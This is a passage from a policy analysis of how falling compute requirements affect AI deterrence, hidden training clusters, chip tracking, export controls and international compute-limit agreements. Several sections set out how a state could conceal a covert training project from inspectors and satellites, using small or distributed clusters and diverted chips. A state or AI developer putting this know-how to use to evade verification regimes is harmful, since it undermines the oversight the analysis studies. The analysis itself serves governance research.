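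Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* likewise considers helium shortages and energy prices as possible threats to chip production, alongside direct attacks on the Gulf states. These were forecasts made during the war, and a shortage of one ingredient is a much smaller problem than the loss of the factories. No real case supports or contradicts the simulation's assumption that chip supply would stay more than 90% below plan for years.

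### Postponing a training run

A developer can also delay its own project. For example, a company might postpone its next large training run by six weeks to improve security while keeping all its chips.

A pause differs from a strike mainly because the company can still use its hardware for something else. If its smaller-scale research continues, its methods keep improving while the large run waits, and the run can then start with better algorithms and perhaps more chips. If hardware grows 2.25× a year and efficiency 3×, a six-week pause raises effective compute by about a quarter, and a run planned for three months could reach the same result in almost three weeks less. The model would then be three to four weeks late instead of six. Research during the pause may also benefit from chips that the large run would have occupied.

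A strike would stop both the training run and the research, and the company could not choose when to resume. If the company instead halted all research and training voluntarily for six weeks, the setback would be much closer to six weeks, even with every chip intact. In either case, competitors could still reach the same capabilities first.

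## Could a rival train on hidden hardware?

A state can destroy only the clusters it can find. No government could currently hide the hardware needed to train a leading model for long, but one could probably keep a thousand chips secret. Efficiency gains matter because they increase what a thousand chips can do.

### What gives a large cluster away

The most obvious sign of a large cluster is its electricity use. At the ratio planned for OpenAI's Texas campus, about half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a cluster of a million would draw nearly 500 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power plant produces. Supplying that much power requires building a plant or a grid connection, and the data center itself takes a year or more to build. Almost all the electricity becomes heat, so the site also needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors where satellites can see it.

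Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the customer records of the few companies that design and make AI chips should show where most chips went, including those that never reached a giant site. A foreign government can't count on having such records for chips that a Chinese company designed and a Chinese factory made, unless China agrees to share them.

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about half a megawatt, roughly what a large office building uses. It doesn't need a new building or power line, and an order of that size wouldn't stand out to a chipmaker.

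A state that finds a data center can use satellite images to see how much power and cooling it has, but not to tell whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute is outside the largest sites, so a state without inspectors on the ground would have to pick out the dangerous project from many ordinary data centers.

### How efficiency gains shrink the cluster

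If a model needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and compute requirements fell 3× a year, the same model would need about 1,100 in 2024 and about 120 in 2026. At 10× a year, it would need 100 in 2024 and a single chip in 2026. The hardware would fit in a smaller building, so the developer could hide it more easily without getting any better at concealment.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think a single leading model could take millions by 2030. A hidden project would therefore usually be some years behind the frontier. Whether that lag is long enough depends on which capability the deterring state fears.

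### How much compute China could hide

The most detailed estimates of hidden capacity come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each government moves its chips into data centers the other can audit, so the forecasters had to estimate how many chips China could hide.

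Their supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval). This range applies to the start of the deal. It assumes that China prepares competently, beginning a year in advance, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation during the diversion. Neither this range nor the median estimate at the time of publication, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, accounts for the chance that the project is discovered later, which is a separate calculation.

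Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, gives the better-known estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range, so it looks like a cautious estimate if it refers to the whole world. But Alexander also makes the much stronger claim that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of *China's* chips. If China had 9% of the world's AI compute, as in the simulation of attacks on data centers, the supplement's range of 0.1–1.4% of the world total would be 1–16% of China's compute, so the United States could be unable to account for almost a sixth of China's chips and still be within that range.

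In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range for hidden hardware is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the low end is eight times the number of chips used to train GPT-4, but a leading training run would be much larger by then. The table assumes that such a run takes 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 2 million chips somewhat faster than Google's TPUv7, and uses the hiding-time formula to estimate when the same model could be trained on the hidden hardware.

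| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of the 5 million needed | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end) | 4% | 35 months | 17 months |
| 500,000 (the scenario's Chinese project) | 10% | 25 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 million (median) | 30% | 13 months | 6 months |
| 2.8 million (high end) | 56% | 6 months | 3 months |

These waits are too short for a real project because they assume it would use every hidden chip for one run, leaving none for experiments. It is better to compare the project's compute with a leading company's total compute. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project says that a hidden effort would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about three years at 3× a year, or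 about a year and a half at 10×.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects a hidden project to need a decade or more to reach superintelligence. When a reader of *AI 2040* asked why this would take over ten years when the leaders would otherwise have needed only one, the group replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The scenario's Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 100 million working on AI research and development worldwide. It would therefore make discoveries slowly, and it could borrow few from others because Plan A holds back algorithmic research everywhere.

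That last assumption makes the estimate a poor guide to deterrence without an agreement. If the rest of the world kept doing research at full speed and publishing some of it, a hidden project could use the results, which would put it closer to the three-year schedule. It would probably also have more chips, since no auditors or shared sales records would limit what it could divert.

Power use limits the larger estimates somewhat. At the Texas ratio, 200,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 95 megawatts, just under the level below which Epoch AI finds sites harder to spot, but 1.5 million would draw about 700 megawatts. A single site of that size would be conspicuous, but developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a large training run may no longer need a large site.

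The forecasters expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to find most hidden projects. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, a team member estimates a chance of about 10% that a hidden project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The same team member gives the deal itself roughly even odds of collapsing or weakening significantly by then.

### Why monitoring has to reach ever smaller clusters

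Barnett considers how falling compute requirements would affect a system of inspections. Under this system, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move every cluster above a certain size into a monitored data center, and leave smaller clusters alone. This works only if training a dangerous model requires a large cluster and every model trained below the compute limit is harmless.

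Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Once a developer can train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, it could do so legally inside a monitored data center, so governments have to lower the limit. Once the developer can train the same model on a cluster too small to be monitored, governments also have to monitor smaller clusters. Each reduction covers more sites and owners, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and makes inspections more intrusive. In Barnett's limiting case, where a single consumer chip is enough to train the model, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers.

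*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) restricts its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. A training run that needs 5,000 chips today would need fewer than 1,000, and so fall outside that range, in about 18 months if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or about 8 months if it improves 10× a year. Alexander argues that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, two governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers.

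Barnett thinks tracking would be much easier today because the vast majority of AI compute is in relatively few large data centers. There are probably hundreds of these, not just the giant campuses. He also warns that a large tracked share can be misleading, since a covert training run depends on the absolute number of untracked chips. If governments lost track of 1% of the world's compute, they would have missed about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but they would miss 2 million in the scenario's 2029. So before any deal takes effect, hidden capacity can grow while the compute needed for a given capability shrinks.

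Inspectors and spies also have to find a hidden training run before it ends. Barnett notes that a finished model can run on just a few chips, and that nobody could verify that its owner had deleted every copy. An attacker who discovers the project after training ends can still destroy the cluster, but that won't remove the model.

### Tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centers to be difficult to find, so they would track chips from the factory onward instead. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and a record of each chip's location works whether the chips are in one building or many. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

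Tracking is more reliable for new chips than for old ones. Barnett thinks it is easier to monitor a handful of factories than to find chips that companies have already sold, and that wide proliferation of hardware may be effectively irreversible. Chip failures help the trackers a little. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion put the typical life of a chip at about five years, after which a hidden project without new supplies would be in trouble. By then, however, efficiency gains of 3× a year would have cut the compute needed for a fixed capability more than 200-fold, so the few chips still working might be enough.

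The record of export controls shows how well governments track chips now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. If the median is right, public evidence covers less than half of what got through, and much of that evidence surfaced only after the chips had left. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a hidden Chinese project.

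Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, and many may be in ordinary commercial data centers. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of the country's total vary widely. This uncertainty makes it impossible to find a hidden cluster by subtracting the known compute from the total. If an agency doesn't know the total to within 10%, for example, it won't notice that 1% is missing. ChinaTalk recommends that Washington require cloud companies to identify their customers.

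Enforcement has improved since some of these chips were shipped. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, American authorities have secretly put location trackers in shipments they consider likely to be diverted. They do this only in selected cases under investigation, so the trackers help expose smuggling networks but don't provide a register of where chips are.

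### Tracking the people

A hidden project also needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement. Three depend on equipment in or attached to the chips, and engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of it. The other three, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, need much less preparation. Intelligence work is the most relevant of the six to deterrence because a state can do it without its rival's consent. Satellite images are only a supplement in their scheme.

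It is unclear how well any of these methods work. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people lie. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one participant put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project with 100,000 chips at over 70%. This is a personal guess about a world where the great powers have already dismantled their chip factories and are unusually determined to stop AI. There is no public record of spies looking for such a project and failing to find it.

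Efficiency gains probably weaken these methods more slowly than they weaken satellite surveillance. A project that needs a tenth of the chips also needs a tenth of the power and a much smaller building, but it may need more than a tenth of the researchers. Barnett adds that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing their absence. Reproducing a known capability is easier, because competent engineers working from published methods may be enough.

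AI that can do the research would remove much of this protection. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to become far less effective once that happens. A hidden project would then need fewer people whose absence could be noticed or who might inform on it.

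## Do efficiency gains favor the side short of chips or the side with more?

A method that lets one state train a model on fewer chips does the same for any other state that learns of it. A hidden or rebuilt project gets more out of each chip, but so does the state that wants to hold it back. How much this shared gain matters depends on whether that state wants to deny its rival a particular capability or just to stay ahead.

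### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the biggest developers too. The paper's measure of efficiency includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

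Suppose one state can put 10²⁶ FLOP into a training run and its rival can put in 10²⁵. Neither adds chips, and both learn of the same 10× efficiency gain every year. A dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP to reach with today's methods.

| | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Who can train the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | Neither |
| After one year | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | The leader |
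| After two years | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | Both |

After a year the follower has caught up with where the leader was, but the leader has moved on by the same factor. The ratio between them stays at ten. If *R* is that ratio, and both sides' hardware and efficiency grow at the rates *h* and *s*, the follower reaches each level later than the leader by

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{h+s}$$

The setback formula also applies here, because having a tenth of a rival's chips is much like having lost nine tenths of an equal stock. If hardware grows 2.5× a year, a side with a tenth of its rival's chips lags by 14 months when efficiency improves 3× a year and by 9 months when it improves 10× a year.

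In practice the gains are not shared equally. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to make many of the discoveries, since they can afford the best researchers. They also expect these developers to keep more of their discoveries secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy would increase *R*.

A follower can narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods, but that only brings it up to the leader's efficiency, and it would still have a tenth of the chips. To get closer, it has to find methods the leader doesn't have or use the leader's own models.

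### A fixed capability or a lasting lead

If a government wants to prevent a rival from ever having a model that can design biological weapons, denying compute can only delay the rival, and each efficiency gain shortens the delay. In the table, the rival can train such a model after two years, however much further the leader has progressed. The leader could use the delay to build defenses with its better models, as Pilz and colleagues suggest for cybersecurity, but they warn that in biotechnology even a superior model may not find a cure for what a weaker one designed.

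A government that only wants to stay ahead is in a better position. If it can limit its rival to a tenth as many chips as it has, shared efficiency gains leave it with ten times the rival's effective compute indefinitely. But that lead may not be enough if the government wants time, for instance to test a new model for a year before anyone else has one. It would have that year if efficiency improved 3× annually, but not if it improved 10×.

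Superintelligence combines the two aims. It is a fixed capability, but the first state to build it might be able to stop everyone else from following. A nine-month lead could be decisive in that case, but otherwise the rival builds it nine months later.

The table also bears on whether a weaker state can stop a stronger one. After two years the leader has ten times the effective compute the dangerous model requires, so it could lose 90% of its chips and still train the model. The follower would need another year to reach that position. Efficiency gains therefore protect the state with more chips from a given strike sooner than they protect the state with fewer. This is a problem for MAIM, which assumes that each AI power can halt the others' projects.

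A July 2026 test of hacking ability shows both a capability spreading and a lead persisting. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing centers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Only four closed American models had completed it before.

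But the best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and they got through 28.5 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. In a separate test on flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, the leading models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A government that had hoped to keep the first capability exclusive had already failed, while one that wanted better hackers than China's had succeeded. (The network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what would happen against a well-protected company.)

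### Export controls as a test

American export controls are the closest thing to a long-running test of denial. China has far fewer chips than the United States, though this is partly because Chinese companies have smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Epoch AI puts the share of the five largest American cloud companies at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

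Huawei, China's main chip designer, is unlikely to close that gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that its total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think the controls make it unlikely to catch up. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that Huawei's flagship AI data center, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and project that it will stay far behind until at least 2028.

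The controls are far from a complete embargo. Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-center AI chips in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese designers together have passed half of the market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of leading models.

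Smuggling also adds to China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points to a gap in trade records, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, closer to 10% of the world's total than 5%. ChinaTalk estimated 2.7 and 2.8 million by two separate methods, one of which also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

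Comparing the American cloud companies' 71% share with 10% for China gives an *R* of about seven, and the formula then predicts that Chinese models should lag by 12 months at 3× a year or 7 months at 10×. With 5% for China, the predicted lag is 16 or 10 months. The comparison is crude because both countries divide their chips among several developers and use many of them for other things.

The real lag looks somewhat shorter than most of these figures. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

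Other measures make the gap look much smaller. In the spring, Stanford's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. For each open release, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how much earlier a public proprietary model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

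Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. V4 Pro seemed only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but CAISI also used private tests, which developers have less opportunity to tune their models for. Kimi K3.1 Pro's two best-known rankings both come from Artificial Analysis, which placed it fourth in the world before adding harder and more private tasks to its index in late October, and twelfth afterwards (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, "Why are American models ahead again?"). It now scores 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the harder tasks exposed a gap that older benchmarks had hidden, which seems plausible given CAISI's results.

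The public gap may also understate the American lead. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

So a large and lasting shortage of chips has probably kept China behind by months rather than years. The controls haven't denied China any particular capability for long, but they may well have helped preserve the American lead.

It is hard to tell how much the export controls helped, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. The formula suggests that even perfect enforcement, which would have denied China the smuggled third of its compute, would have put it only another one and a half to two and a half months behind.

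### How much is distillation?

If Chinese companies lag by less than their chips would suggest, one possible reason is that they learn from American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that federal agencies have accused six of them of training on such models, though analysts told her this was not the only explanation. The other main candidate is efficient training. Anthropic also blames unauthorized distillation, and Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic wants tighter export controls in response. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a stake in this explanation.

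The reason for the gap matters more for deterrence than its exact size. A company that developed its own efficient training methods would keep them whatever happened to American policy, but distillation works only as long as there is a better model to learn from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, and consider distillation especially important because it may be both influential and fixable.

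If distillation does explain much of China's progress, Chinese developers would slow down soon after their American rivals did and could not easily overtake them. Chinese developers would also slow down if American companies kept their best models to themselves. 祁 reports that American companies are already trying to limit what competitors can learn from their models. Effective limits would force Chinese companies to rely more on their own chips and original methods, so a shortage of chips would hurt them more than it has so far.

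### What DeepSeek showed

The best-known argument that efficiency can defeat export controls rests on the models DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3's final training run was notably cheap. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It was 130 days behind the best public American model by Raschka's measure, and it briefly matched the top American system in the AI Index's comparison. 祁 recalls that some people in the industry came to expect leading models to become a commodity.

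DeepSeek showed that the access effect is strong. A company with restricted access to chips could reproduce a recent capability within months, using a fraction of the usual training compute. This was a failure for a government trying to deny China that capability.

DeepSeek didn't show that a company short of chips could take the lead and hold it. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. Seven months later, V4 Pro had improved on cost. It was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and V4 Pro was still eight months behind the frontier.

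DeepSeek openly documented V3's methods, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. When the follower publishes its methods and the leader doesn't, the leader can use both sides' discoveries. An embargo may push a rival to invent better methods, but if the rival publishes them, the side with more chips can use them too.

### Bigger gains at scale or diminishing returns?

The leader's advantage should grow if some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs instead of giving both sides the same multiple. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments with LSTMs and transformers that progress in algorithms has favored developers with more compute. They estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× from better hardware, while developers at the frontier gained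 a factor of thousands. But this comparison exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because Chinese companies train models with far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP and have already adopted the transformer.

Three members of the same MIT group reached a seemingly opposite conclusion a few months earlier. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the largest. They start from a published scaling law for a model's loss *L*, its average error in predicting text, when it is trained with effective compute *C*:

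$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

More compute only reduces the second term, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the difference in loss is

$$1070\,C^{-0.155}\left(10^{0.155}-1\right)$$

where *C* is now the leader's compute. Whenever both sides' effective compute grows tenfold, this difference shrinks by 30%. In the example with two states, it falls from 0.043 to 0.030 after a year and 0.021 after two, although the leader always has ten times as much compute.

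The convergence doesn't require the follower to keep pace with the leader's spending. In the paper's main case, the follower spends a constant $1,000 while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. The leader's advantage grows for roughly three years, then declines. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

The two papers are compatible because one is about how much compute an improvement saves and the other is about how much performance that compute yields. A leader's advantage in effective compute could grow while its advantage in predicting text shrinks. But a state that fears its rival's AI cares more about what the model can do than about how well it predicts text.

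Small differences in error rates can matter greatly in long tasks. An AI model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in only 13%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. They are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which teach AI models more than how to imitate human text, or to contests in which each side looks for situations its opponent can't handle. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a slight edge may bring most of the reward in zero-sum competition.

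The paper's data are mixed. Models that are cheap to use have narrowed the gap with the best ones, but among models of a given size the gap seems constant or growing. CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit the idea that convergence depends on the task. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one university mathematics competition, where neither could improve much, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

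Diminishing returns therefore weaken a lead most in tasks that models have nearly mastered. The lead is more likely to last in long, difficult or adversarial work, which includes most of what worries governments. But if the concern is a fixed capability, a lead protects only temporarily, because the follower eventually crosses the threshold.

### Chips for running the model

A state that trains a model with little compute still needs chips to run it. Each running copy occupies chips, so a state with ten times as many chips as a rival with an equally good model can run ten times as many copies, or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use this advantage for defense even after smaller ones have matched their models' quality, for example by having far more copies search for security flaws.

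Here too, the advantage depends on the aim. A single cyberattack or weapon design is a job of fixed size, and better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to run a model of given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a job that takes 1,000 chips today will take about 330 next year and 110 the year after. A state with a small hidden cluster could soon do it, so denying chips does little to prevent misuse that needs only a few copies of a model. Running an economy or an army with AI is different, because the amount of useful work has no obvious limit and the side with more chips can always do more of it.

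Chinese chips are also better suited to inference than to training. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that they fall short for training but are beginning to compete for inference. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to Nvidia's H100 in computing power and is much faster than the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, though it has less memory bandwidth than either. Export controls on the most advanced chips therefore hinder deployment less than they hinder training. China's remaining problem is quantity, because Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia.

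Bombing also hinders deployment less than withholding chips does. A state can spread copies of a model across ordinary data centers, so an attacker would have to destroy a large share of the country's total compute instead of a few training sites. A long chip shortage reduces that total wherever the chips are. The leading side probably also has more room to expand. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute is probably not in use by frontier developers, and American companies own most of it.

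The shortage may eventually slow training as well. Pilz and colleagues note that if AI models become good enough at research, developers with more compute could run more of them to find further efficiency gains. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips would then have fewer automated researchers as well as smaller training runs, and would depend more on discoveries that its rival published or failed to protect.

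## Can the deterrent, or an agreement in its place, be made to last?

Supporters and critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction both treat it as temporary. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AI a moving target, unlike nuclear weapons. Because algorithms would keep improving, they think deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently. They still consider it worth studying, because a few extra years could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to prepare. But if the rivals remain hostile throughout, they think the standoff could well end in escalation.

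Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM on similar terms. They say it has to hold only "for some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Efficiency gains may leave little time for that move, since on the earlier figures a large training run could fit on a small hidden cluster within two to four years.

### Would sabotage deter anyone in the meantime?

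Like the original proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on how vulnerable AI projects are now. They argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that a developer would lose ground to its competitors while it tried to protect itself.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less confident that an attack would achieve much. The victim could rebuild its data center or move the training run to another one, and work on algorithms needs no central site. An attacker that doubts its strike will succeed also has to consider retaliation. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

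Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, raise another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose if it went ahead and its rival struck. Efficiency gains strengthen this objection because they shorten the delay a strike causes. A state that holds back for three years loses three years. If it goes ahead and loses 90% of its chips and future deliveries, the setback formula gives a delay of only 14 months with efficiency gains of 3× a year, so judged by delay alone, the state does better to defy the threat.

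Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant rival would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. That seems right, but it means the deterrent depends more on punishment as denial gets weaker.

A state also has to know when to carry out its threat. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, compute and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said had surprised them. A government that watches only hardware could attack a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. It could also overlook a new design that makes a small cluster dangerous, and efficiency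 gains make that mistake more likely every year.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs precise limits. They think it is clearly worth stopping a huge fleet of AIs from designing its own successors without human help. They say that in most projections such a fleet would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Arnold fears a breakthrough could come too fast for them to respond. The fleet may also become harder to spot, because running a model of a given ability takes less hardware every year.

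In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests how states could slow this erosion. Governments that prefer to remain vulnerable to each other could agree to keep their compute in central locations, even when they no longer need to, and not to fortify it. They could also threaten to attack any large underground data center. This would keep known projects exposed, but a government could still cheat by using small hidden clusters. Its rivals would therefore have to send inspectors, and by then the deterrent would have turned into an arms control agreement.

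### Can denial be repaired?

Denial can achieve more if governments act before compute requirements fall further. Barnett supports acting early because nobody knows how widely chips can spread, or how capable models can become, before restraint becomes impossible, and governments may never get a clear warning. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. For example, a state that refuses inspections can change its mind, while the loss of control over existing chips would be difficult to undo. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

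This is a good argument for early measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be distant, such as registering chips and keeping their production in a few factories. It is a much weaker argument for early strikes, which could start a war over a danger that is only predicted.

Another option is to destroy 90% of the hardware again whenever the project recovers, which would take five strikes over five years at 3× a year and seven at 10×. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the attacker might run out of methods, because each attack uses one up and the defender keeps improving its security. Covert methods would probably fail first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

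A state could also steal a rival's model weights instead of attacking its compute. This narrows the gap between the two sides, and the commenter who defends MAIM counts it as sabotage. But theft doesn't delay the targeted project, and it may spread efficient methods as well as weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the resulting security dilemma, in which projects have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them.

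Economic sanctions are a form of punishment, so they don't lose force as models need fewer chips. But they require good evidence that the rival has crossed a line, and that evidence gets harder to find as projects shrink.

The most promising fix is to use the delay that deterrence creates to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation could reinforce each other, since deterrence would give governments more time and cooperation would let them achieve more with it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They think spying and the threat of sabotage could serve this purpose at first, and inspections could gradually replace them.

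This is more plausible for a threat than for an actual attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that too much hostility could ruin most cooperation, and a government that has just lost its data centers to an attack may be unwilling to admit inspectors. Talks also can't go on indefinitely. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an agreement that governments sign three years from now would have to cover clusters one twenty-seventh the size of those it would need to cover today.

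### Limits on training, chips and research

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would prevent developers from training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) again.

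Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and put them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would initially have physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. People could go on using existing AI models. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate to disrupting its AI development. The threat to destroy compute would therefore remain as the agreement's last means of enforcement.

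A rough calculation shows why the team also wants to restrict research. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the upper limit. If algorithms did not improve, their owner would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if efficiency improved 3× a year, then after about 18 months a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²³. The owner could then train it in a year, without any inspector seeing the cluster. At 10× a year, this would become possible after about eight months.

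Lowering the limits would help only for a while. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, governments would have to reduce the limit to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over ten years to hold capabilities at the level 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve today. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about 12 hours. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try.

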